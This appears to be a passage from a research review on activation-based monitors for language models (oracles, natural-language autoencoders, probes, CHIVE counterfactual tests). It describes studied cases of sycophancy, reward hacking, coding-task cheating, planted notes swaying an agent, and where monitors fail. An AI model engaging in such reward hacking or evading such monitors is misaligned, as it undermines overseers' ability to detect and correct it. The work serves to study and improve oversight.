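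Finally, the proof concerns how much information is present, but a real monitor may not be able to use all of it. Bazzani and Mossing found that, in one case, descriptions of activations helped more than the text. They collected blog posts, prose from 1700 to 1920, and essays in English by people with nine different native languages, and removed documents that gave away the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B for the author's age group, the period or the native language, in 32 wordings. For nearly every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the document.

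The documents did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. Qwen3-8B either couldn't use it or didn't report it when asked. Part of the gain may also come from the NLA's training, which began with examples in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the features of a text that best predict what comes next. These examples may have taught the NLA to comment on things that Qwen3-8B normally ignores. Developers who can afford a stronger text monitor may not need the descriptions.

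### The same tokens in different contexts

Researchers can test what information an oracle uses by giving it activations from the same tokens in two different contexts. If its answers do not change, it is probably relying on those tokens alone.

Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could recover context using 25 pairs of puzzles, each with one complete puzzle and one that lacked necessary information. For example, one puzzle might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. From Qwen3-32B's reasoning on both, they took 54 fragments that don't show whether the puzzle is complete, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received the activations for each fragment from both contexts and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave the same verdict for both contexts on 53 of the 54 fragments. It never identified what was missing, and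 it reported missing information 59 percent of the time when the puzzle was complete.

The oracle clearly failed to recover the context, but this result does not show why. The activations for a few neutral words may contain little information about the puzzle, and the model may not have detected the gap. A probe trained to tell the two contexts apart would help distinguish these explanations from a weakness in the oracle.

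The same researchers asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack, or revise its reasoning. On arithmetic problems, about 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific. Only about 5 percent remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then took mathematics, logic and physics cases that the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning to make the model backtrack at the same words for a different reason. Many edits failed because the model no longer backtracked or did so for an unrelated reason.

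In 15 edited chains of thought, every time the oracle changed its answer correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens whose activations it received. For example, a model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers changed this to a check of the last digit. The oracle received only the activations for ". Wait,", and its answer switched from identities to digits. The words "units digit" came directly before those tokens. The oracle had recovered context from outside its input, which would help only a monitor that lacked the text.

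AObench includes a task of this kind, which supplies the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way. Bauer and colleagues report a large improvement on this task with their new training method. The biggest change was to the training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cuts a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The answer should be hard to work out from the text of the first part, but plausibly present in the activations from that part. Replacing only the old questions about system prompts with these raised the chance-adjusted average on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310.

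An oracle can still pass this task by reconstructing the earlier text, since that text differs between the two contexts. To rule out text inversion, the whole text must be the same and the difference must lie in the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) met this condition with Taboo in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three versions of each of four models, one to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and gave all three the same prompts, which contained none of these words. They described the activations with NLAs trained only on the original models. At the tokens shared by all three versions, the descriptions contained the version's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent.

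Jakkli and colleagues found a similar effect without changing the weights. They added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations, which left its text almost the same. A language model that read the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. Both experiments show that these tools can detect something that is not in the text. However, the conditions were favourable, because training a model on one secret word, or adding the same vector throughout, may leave a much stronger trace than most of what a monitor would look for.

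Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a counterpart to the oracle that received the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well, though they do not consider this strong evidence. They argue that if such a model matched oracles on every task, oracles would be no better as monitors but would still be useful for interpretability, because they could show whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information. In the multiplication example, the oracle's answer indicates that information about the last-digit check had reached the activations for ". Wait,". This could help a researcher trace how the model comes to backtrack, even though a monitor could have read the words "units digit" in the text.

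## Predicting what caused the answer

The oracle's answer about the units digit did not show that the last-digit check made the model backtrack. Causal claims need more evidence than that. A claim such as "the hint caused the answer" can mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim about the hint | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the hint | A probe or another monitor recovers that information in new cases |
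| The hint changed the answer | A counterfactual run without the hint ends in a different answer |
| The model computes its answer from that representation of the hint | Someone edits the representation, leaves the text alone, and the answer changes as predicted |

In the story where the model answers B with or without the hint, a probe may well detect the hint even though it did not change the answer. The model may still have used the hint, if it made B more likely when B was already the most likely answer. A hint can also change an answer without a linear probe detecting it, because the model may not store the hint along any single direction.

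An overseer who wants to know whether a planted note made an agent accept bad code needs the counterfactual claim, which is that the agent would not have accepted the code without the note. People who want to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations care more about whether the model uses a particular representation. This also affects how far to trust a monitor, because a pattern in the activations that merely accompanies the cause may disappear on new data.

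### Readable but unused

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons why a probe can be accurate without detecting anything the model uses. The probe may detect a feature that only correlates with the target property, later layers may not use the property, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task to check directly whether a model uses a piece of information. The model reads a list of moves and must work out the resulting state. In one version, the moves combine like the symmetries of a square, where flipping and then turning gives a different result from turning and then flipping. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of that bit.

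The researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One was the original model, one had trained only on final answers, and one had trained to write out the state after every move. At the token for the current bit, they changed the activation so that it encoded the opposite bit:

h → h + P(μ(s′) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average activation in the current state s, s′ is the same state with the bit reversed, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen directions. The visible text stayed the same. If the model computes the next state from this activation, its next bit should follow from s′. The test used only cases where s and s′ lead to different next bits.

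| Version of the model | Accuracy of a probe for the next bit | How often the model's next bit followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | About 50% (chance) |
| Trained on final answers | 76% | About 50% (chance) |
| Trained to write every state | 96% | 91% |

In the first two versions, a probe could partly read the next bit, but the edit did not steer the model towards it. Their score of 50 percent suggests that they were guessing the next bit, because a model that ignored the edit and tracked the original state correctly would have followed the edit almost 0 percent of the time. The third version did roughly this after random edits of the same kind (2 percent). Neither of the first two versions had learned to write intermediate states, so part of the failure may come from the format of the test.

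The third version also passed a stricter check. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match the new move. So the edit had given the model a state to work from, rather than simply pushing it towards a particular answer.

Without such a check, a successful edit can also mislead, because an oversized edit can change the answer even if the model never computes it that way. Shih and colleagues also tested steering vectors, directions that researchers add to an activation to make a model perform a task, such as putting a verb into the past tense. The vector that worked in Qwen was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on prompts that demonstrated the task correctly and on prompts that did not. When the vector was shortened to that typical length, it had almost no effect.

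A failed edit may be just as hard to interpret. Han and colleagues pushed activations towards a different candidate in their logic puzzles. To check the method, they did this at the position where the model writes its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. They had decided beforehand that they could not interpret the experiment if this check failed, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses what their probe reads.

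### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

Even when a probe's direction does influence the model, most of what the probe reads may be irrelevant to the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B while the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. They split the activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

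h ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength. The researchers ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and then by how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer for 13 percent of statements, and removing 54 reversed it for 27 percent. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6 percent, and removing random features reversed 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12 percent reversed for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. The probe-only features may therefore matter somewhat, but the probe's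 weights do not show which features matter most.

Similarly, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing probe directions from models that solve Sudoku and mazes had about as little effect as removing random ones. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes probes that put large weights on directions with almost no effect on the network's output.

A counterfactual pair of prompts can help researchers decide where to intervene. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep the model's response fixed and train a small module to edit the model's activations so that the next-token probabilities under one prompt match those under an altered prompt. The locations where the edits matter most suggest where the change in the prompt acts. Im and colleagues treat these locations as hypotheses and recommend testing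 them by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

### Asking an oracle about sycophancy

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle directly whether the user had influenced a model's answer. They used Scruples stories like those in their A/B test, in which the hint reliably changed Qwen3-32B's answer from A to B. With the hint, the model's chain of thought argued for B without mentioning the user's opinion. The researchers gave the oracle activations from various points in the run and asked questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

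At most positions, the oracle could barely tell the ten prompts with hints from the ten without. Its AUROC was 0.60 when given activations from the model's whole response, which is compatible with guessing for so few prompts.

A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues measured this on the probe's training data and warn that it is probably too high. Each activation in a model of this size has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can often separate a small training set even if the labels are random. The 0.77 therefore does not show that a probe would detect sycophancy in new cases.

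The test also could not distinguish hints that affected the answer from hints that were only present. It counted every run with a hint as positive and every run without one as negative, so even a high score would not have shown that the oracle could identify causes.

### CHIVE

Hints are artificial, and the person who planted them knows where to look for the cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for causes in ordinary conversations. Their automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

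1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. An agent running on Opus tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes/no question to every response.
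4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the procedure drops weakly supported investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Since "random" is between 0 and 1, randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The agent also removed the surrounding code, but the mistake remained about as common as before. The agent concluded that the names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake.

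Karvonen and colleagues base the labels on the measured effects of the edits rather than on these explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation yields up to four claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they discard claims in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

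The wide gap protects the labels from most sampling noise, but not all. If an edit lowered the true rate from 65 to 35 percent, two samples of 30 responses would show a change of 15 points or less about 11 percent of the time. The false claims are harder than random ones would be, because the agent had thought each one worth testing.

Three filters then remove claims with vague mechanisms, edits whose effect a second agent could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, these filters and a selection step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. Some behaviour is unstable, as when a small change of wording changes a character's name from Sarah to Anna, and the researchers did not expect anyone to predict that.

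### Predictions with and without the tools

A predictor is a language model, such as Opus 4.8, that receives the transcript and one claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. The transcript-only baseline gets nothing else. Each of the other predictors can also call one tool up to five times. They can question an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, or get NLA descriptions or a list of active SAE features for up to 32 tokens per call. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The predictors can't edit prompts or activations, because that would mean running the experiment they are supposed to predict.

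The table gives the AUROCs for claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B or on the unfiltered claims. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and tokens, and had another model spend a night trying to improve the prompts, but neither helped.

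They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on. The baseline rose to 0.87, and the tools still added nothing. Even so, the chain of thought did not always reveal the cause. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

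### Descriptions without the link

The tools changed the predictors' yes/no judgements on 8 to 16 percent of claims, depending on the tool. An NLA helped, for example, when Gemma misread a piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The NLA's descriptions repeated that idea without mentioning the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly judged that removing it would make no difference.

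In another conversation, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set for themselves, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. When given only the transcript, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere except in that default setting.

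Karvonen and colleagues explain the overall result by noting that the tools' outputs usually mention both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never state that one led to the other. NLA descriptions stated the link explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims. Reading the descriptions at every token, not only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 percent of claims.

Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. These clues alone separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding the clues to that predictor raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so they provided little information beyond what was already in the text.

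NLA outputs that didn't mention a link also seem to have misled the predictors. When the outputs changed a judgement, more than 80 percent of the changes were towards "no effect". The tool mainly made predictors less likely to judge a claim true, so accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

This failure is understandable because an NLA describes one activation from one run, while the label is based on comparing 30 responses to one prompt with 30 responses to another. The description may be right that the model is thinking about "max" and "min" without indicating what would happen if the names were different. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools could extract the causal information from the activations or whether the activations lack it, in which case a tool would need the model's weights. They also don't know the highest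 achievable score, since some of these outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

### What the result means for system cards

Tools like these had worked better on models with a secret trained into them. With those models, an investigator could look in the tool's output for something that appeared nowhere in the conversation, such as the hidden word in Taboo. In CHIVE, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in the output.

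In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviour in CHIVE is fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. The company's system cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. They say this behaviour may have clearer representations inside the model, so the result may not apply to it, but they concede that failing on the simpler kind is not encouraging.

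Many statements in system cards describe what a model believed, for instance that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That example is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it thought this illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. A tool might detect the belief correctly without identifying any cause of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence until someone tests them by intervening. They add that most case studies in system cards do not show what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone.

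Karvonen and colleagues found that two older versions of Claude could usually guess explanations that an NLA had helped to find, which weakens another defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. The researchers took four published cases, including the replies in Russian to English prompts, described only the behaviour to each version, and asked for five possible causes, ten times each. In every case, each version listed the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 listed it first nine times. The tools could still help to choose between such guesses, but they added nothing on that task in CHIVE.

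### Training a model to predict its own counterfactuals

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. After a conversation, they asked the target model whether a certain edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour, and rewarded it for the correct "Yes" or "No". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

They then tested the models on hints, which had not been part of the training. The model's answer agreed with the hint in every case, as in Oldfield and colleagues' test, but in half of the cases the model would have given the same answer without it. The table shows how often each predictor predicted that removing the hint would change the answer. Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts for comparison.

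| Target model | Predictor | User's opinion: mattered | User's opinion: made no difference | Exam hint: mattered | Exam hint: made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
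| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

The untrained Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, so its answers were uninformative. After training, it did better than Opus on users' opinions but still raised many false alarms on exam questions. The larger model rarely identified the hint as the cause even after training, but its AUROC improved substantially, so part of its problem is a badly placed cut-off. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC.

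Training on open-ended explanations worked less well. The trained models wrote confident explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Opus also had trouble with open-ended questions. When asked why a model had given its verdict on a story, Opus cited the user's opinion as the cause every time, even when the opinion had made no difference. It treated the presence of this hint in the transcript as the cause, although it could often tell whether the hint had mattered when asked specifically about removing it.

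A model that answers questions about its own conversation might draw on its internal states as well as the text. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the test showed no sign that either had privileged information about itself. They note that earlier work with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on hints. One explanation they suggest is that this advantage takes more training data to appear when the behaviour is varied.

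*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a clear advantage for an "observer", a new role in which Qwen3.6-27B learns to answer questions about what it does in its normal role as an assistant. Part of the observer's training uses counterfactual questions made with CHIVE's method. Averaged over five tests, including tests for sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a text monitor and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen reached 0.684 and 0.647.

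This is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. Training without any counterfactual questions already gave 0.904. In the sycophancy test, the user's opinion always contradicted the model's usual answer. The model adopted the user's opinion in the positive cases and kept its usual answer in the negative ones. A monitor could therefore get nearly all of them right by checking whether the answer agreed with the user, which is the shortcut that Karvonen and colleagues' hint test rules out. The two larger models also did worse than the text monitor, a different model with no training on Qwen, so something other than their lack of access to Qwen's internal states may have limited their performance.

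### Irrelevant details in physics problems

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) combine a probe, counterfactual prompts and interventions. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 2 kg and a speed of 6 m/s, and also mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m². The other three versions of this problem change only the floor area. Algebra software confirmed for every problem that the irrelevant detail cannot affect the answer.

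Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules in all four versions. But when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 m², the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this influence, so Mishra and colleagues measure the largest drop in log-probability from the first version x_0 to any other version x_j:

S = max_j [ log p(y | x_0) − log p(y | x_j) ]

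Here y is the correct answer. They call a problem sensitive if S is at least 0.5, which means the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive on half of the 140 problems they labelled and Llama-3.1-8B on 23 percent. Some of the largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the correct answer.

A linear probe then had to predict whether a problem was sensitive from Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt. These are the AUROCs on 135 problems:

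| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe for whether the answer will be correct | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Chain of thought | 0.599 |

The sensitivity probe's lead over entropy was 0.033, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. The comparison also favoured the sensitivity probe, because the probe averaged the activations from all four versions of a problem and the researchers reported the best of 28 layers. A separately tuned probe that used one version at a time scored 0.747. The correctness probe did just as well without training on sensitivity, which suggests that both probes partly detect difficult problems. But difficulty does not fully explain the sensitivity probe's performance, because the probe still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed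 the part of its output that the correctness probe could account for.

To find out what produces the sensitivity, they switched off attention heads, the parallel units through which a layer brings in information from other tokens. They used 20 problems on which Qwen was strongly sensitive and measured

recovery = (S_before − S_after) / S_before

A recovery of 1 means that the drop in confidence has disappeared. Switching off four heads at layer 16 gave an average recovery of 1.87, nearly all of it due to a single head. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02, and accuracy on other problems barely changed. This is good evidence that the head helps to carry the detail's influence. But a recovery of 1.87 means that the model became more confident with the distracting number than in the original version, so switching off the heads did not simply make it behave as if it ignored the detail.

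The probe's own direction had a weaker effect. Adding it to the activations for problems on which Qwen was stable made the model more sensitive, but only 37 percent of those problems crossed the threshold, even at twice the probe's normal scale. The directions for two kinds of irrelevant detail were almost perpendicular, although switching off the same heads reduced sensitivity to both. The probe seems to detect effects of the influence that vary with the kind of detail, while the heads act closer to the influence's source.

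Switching off heads in the same way had no reliable effect in Llama or in a reasoning model from DeepSeek at the places the researchers tried. Recovery divides by the original drop, so it becomes unstable when that drop is small. Mishra and colleagues say a fair test of those two models would need problems on which each shows a large drop.

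## Whether activations add anything to the transcript

An activation monitor can score highly using only information that is also in the transcript. It may work by text inversion, which was enough to match the trained decoder in Li and colleagues' tests, or it may detect that a question is hard, which a different model could do without the activations. To show that the activations were needed, researchers have to compare the monitor with a baseline that lacks the activations or part of the information they provide.

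| Comparison | What a higher score for the activation monitor suggests |
|---|---|
| A text monitor | The activations helped, unless the monitor also had more training or saw more of the context |
| A monitor that reads another model's activations for the same text | Something specific to the target model helped |
| The same kind of monitor on a replay of the run in another form | The activations of the original run helped |
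| Guessing, on cases with the same text and different labels | The text alone could not have been enough |

### A hack that anyone can see

A small experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training grades answers, shows that a near-perfect score can mean little. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer, which the prompt mentioned as a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied that answer.

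A linear probe on the average activation of the output separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that checked whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe's AUROC was 0.565 at the last token of the prompt, where it could have given a warning before the model wrote anything.

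The experimenter then tried to produce a better disguised hack by requiring several lines of working. The model got better at arithmetic and never learned to fake the working. So the experiment shows that a probe adds nothing when the hack is visible in the transcript, but it could not test hidden hacks, which are the ones people want probes to detect.

### Another model's activations

Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly are a good case for the second comparison, because models tend to find the same questions hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied such probes for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each target model, they gave the questions to all three models and trained a separate linear probe on each model's activations at the last token of the question. All three probes predicted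 whether the target's answer would be correct.

On the full test sets, the target model's own activations had no consistent advantage over those of other models. In mathematics, an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and writes no answers, did about as well. Gemma's activations were slightly better than the others at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success.

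Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage of predicting a model's correctness from its own activations. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects whether Gemma can recall a fact also predicts fairly well whether Llama can. The researchers rescored the same probes using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the target model's own activations had an advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but none in mathematics. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which fits the idea that it comes from which facts each model has memorized.

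The advantage is small. The researchers estimate that using the model's own activations closes about 5 percent of the distance to a perfect score. When they repeated the analysis with a fourth, larger model, the differences in AUROC for the original three were between 0.015 and 0.034 on factual questions. Their figures imply that the probes on the model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Part of the advantage may come from the selection, which handicaps the other model's probe because any sign in that model's activations that it knows the answer must point to the wrong prediction.

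Much of such probes' performance seems to come from the topic of the question. When the target model received only the names and nouns from each question, probes on its activations kept between 54 and 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. They kept 76 percent on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school word problems. A phrase like "savings account" indicates very little about a problem's difficulty, unlike a word such as "eigenvalue", which indicates a hard problem.

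### Replaying the run in another form

Oldfield and colleagues kept the target model fixed and changed only the form in which it processed the conversation. They wanted to measure the value of native access, which means reading the activations of the very run that produced the behaviour. They trained their adapter monitors, which read the stored keys and values of a whole run, on four versions of each run:

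- the original
- a replay of the exact text with a system prompt in front, saying that the conversation comes from an earlier run
- a replay of the exact text inside a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what
- a replay in which GPT-5.4-nano had reworded the story.

All four monitors had the same size, settings and labels, and each had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer in the original run. If only the original activations contained the evidence, the monitors trained on replays should have done much worse.

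The pull-request test concerned whether a planted note had made the agent accept a piece of code. Its reworded version changed the agent's instructions and the format of the retrieved data, but not the code. The researchers could use only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted nearly every request or rejected nearly every one. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

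| Monitor | Hint: Qwen3-14B | Hint: Qwen3-32B | Hint: Gemma-4-12B | Hint: Gemma-4-31B | Pull request: Qwen3-14B | Pull request: Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, asked without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Logit margin of the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained on reworded replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
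| Trained on single-message replay | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Trained on replay with system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Trained on original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The original run gave the best trained monitor in every column, leading the better of the two replays with unchanged wording by 0.004 to 0.014. Even a lead this small can matter near the top of the scale. For Qwen3-32B on hints, it removes about a third of the remaining ranking errors. With a fixed cut-off, the original run improved the F1 score by up to 0.04 on hints and up to 0.01 on pull requests.

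The 95 percent interval for the lead over these replays excluded zero in every case except Gemma-4-12B on hints. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the five training runs used different random splits of the same data and so their test sets overlap.

Rewording lowered the scores more, partly because the original activations were lost and partly because some labels changed. In 13 to 17 percent of the hint test cases, the reworded story had a different label from the original because the model's answer without the hint had changed. In those cases, a monitor that perfectly predicted the hint's effect on the reworded story would be wrong about the original.

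The experiment has no monitor that works without the target model. Every replay uses the target's own weights, and adding a system prompt to an otherwise identical conversation probably changes the computation only slightly. The small gap therefore measures how much the original activations add to a close copy of them. It does not show that some other model could reach 0.95 by reading the transcript.

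### The logit margin

The second row of the table needs no trained monitor. It uses only the scores that the target model gave to its two possible answers. If the hint points to B, the logit margin is

log p(A) − log p(B) = z_A − z_B

where z_A and z_B are the model's scores for the two tokens in the run with the hint. The model answered B in every test case, so the margin is never above zero. If B had a probability of 0.55 and A had 0.45, the margin is −0.2. If B had 0.99 and A had 0.01, it is −4.6. The idea is that a model that only just chose B would probably have chosen A without the hint.

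If the hint lowered the margin by the same constant c in every story, the margin without the hint would be z_A − z_B + c, and the model would have answered A exactly when z_A − z_B was above −c. The margin would then rank every positive case above every negative one, for an AUROC of 1. Its actual AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 suggests that the hint's effect varies only moderately between stories, compared with how much the margin without the hint varies.

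The effect of the planted note in the pull-request test seems less regular, at least for Qwen3-14B, where the margin did little better than guessing. For Gemma-4-12B the margin did better than every trained monitor, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Oldfield and colleagues suspect the monitor had too little training data, since Gemma's training set for this task was less than half the size of any other.

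The transcript records only the chosen answer, not the margin. But an operator who logs the probabilities of the answer tokens already has the margin and doesn't need a probe to get it. Calculating the margin also requires a short list of possible answers, so it has no obvious equivalent for a long reply or a series of actions.

### Cases near the tipping point

Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at the stories whose label changed when they were reworded. They used the original labels to score the monitors already trained on the original wording. All the predictors did worse on these stories than on the rest. The decline was clearest for the margin, whose AUROC fell by up to 0.275. The monitors trained on the original run had the highest average for all four models, and their lead was often larger than on the full test set.

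A likely reason is that the model is nearly undecided on these stories, so a slight change of wording can change its answer. The margins would then be close together and rank the cases poorly, and a close copy of the run might give a different answer. The researchers don't claim to know why native access helps.

These stories are useful for testing monitors, but an overseer could identify them only by running the original story without the hint, which would make the monitor unnecessary.

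Native access also helped in the reverse test, which the researchers ran only on Qwen3-14B. In this test, the monitor reads the neutral run, and the wording of the hint appears only in the question that follows. The monitor trained on the original run again did best, so its advantage cannot depend entirely on traces that a hint leaves in the activations. Some of the advantage may come from signs of how strongly the model favoured its first answer.

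### A model that learns to observe itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a much larger gain. Its observer and assistant are two roles of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so the observer can use everything the model computed while processing the conversation.

The first stage of training has about 50,000 examples. In half of them, the observer reads a user's prompt and predicts something about the reply, such as its opening phrase. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these questions and answers after reading five sampled replies. In the other half, a system prompt gave the assistant a persona or habit, and the observer answers questions about the resulting reply without seeing that prompt. Further training on the assistant's original outputs keeps the assistant from changing too much.

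The five tests cover sycophancy, false answers to questions with a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tasks, lies such as claiming to be human, and value leakage. In the value-leakage test, Qwen might estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes after reading that a high estimate will trigger a donation to a bad cause. The monitor must predict whether the donation information shifts Qwen's estimates up, down or not at all. The table gives the average AUROC over the five tests.

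| Monitor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but in the assistant's role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Untrained Qwen, reading the transcript as text | 0.793 |
| Untrained Qwen, asked in the same conversation | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
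| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

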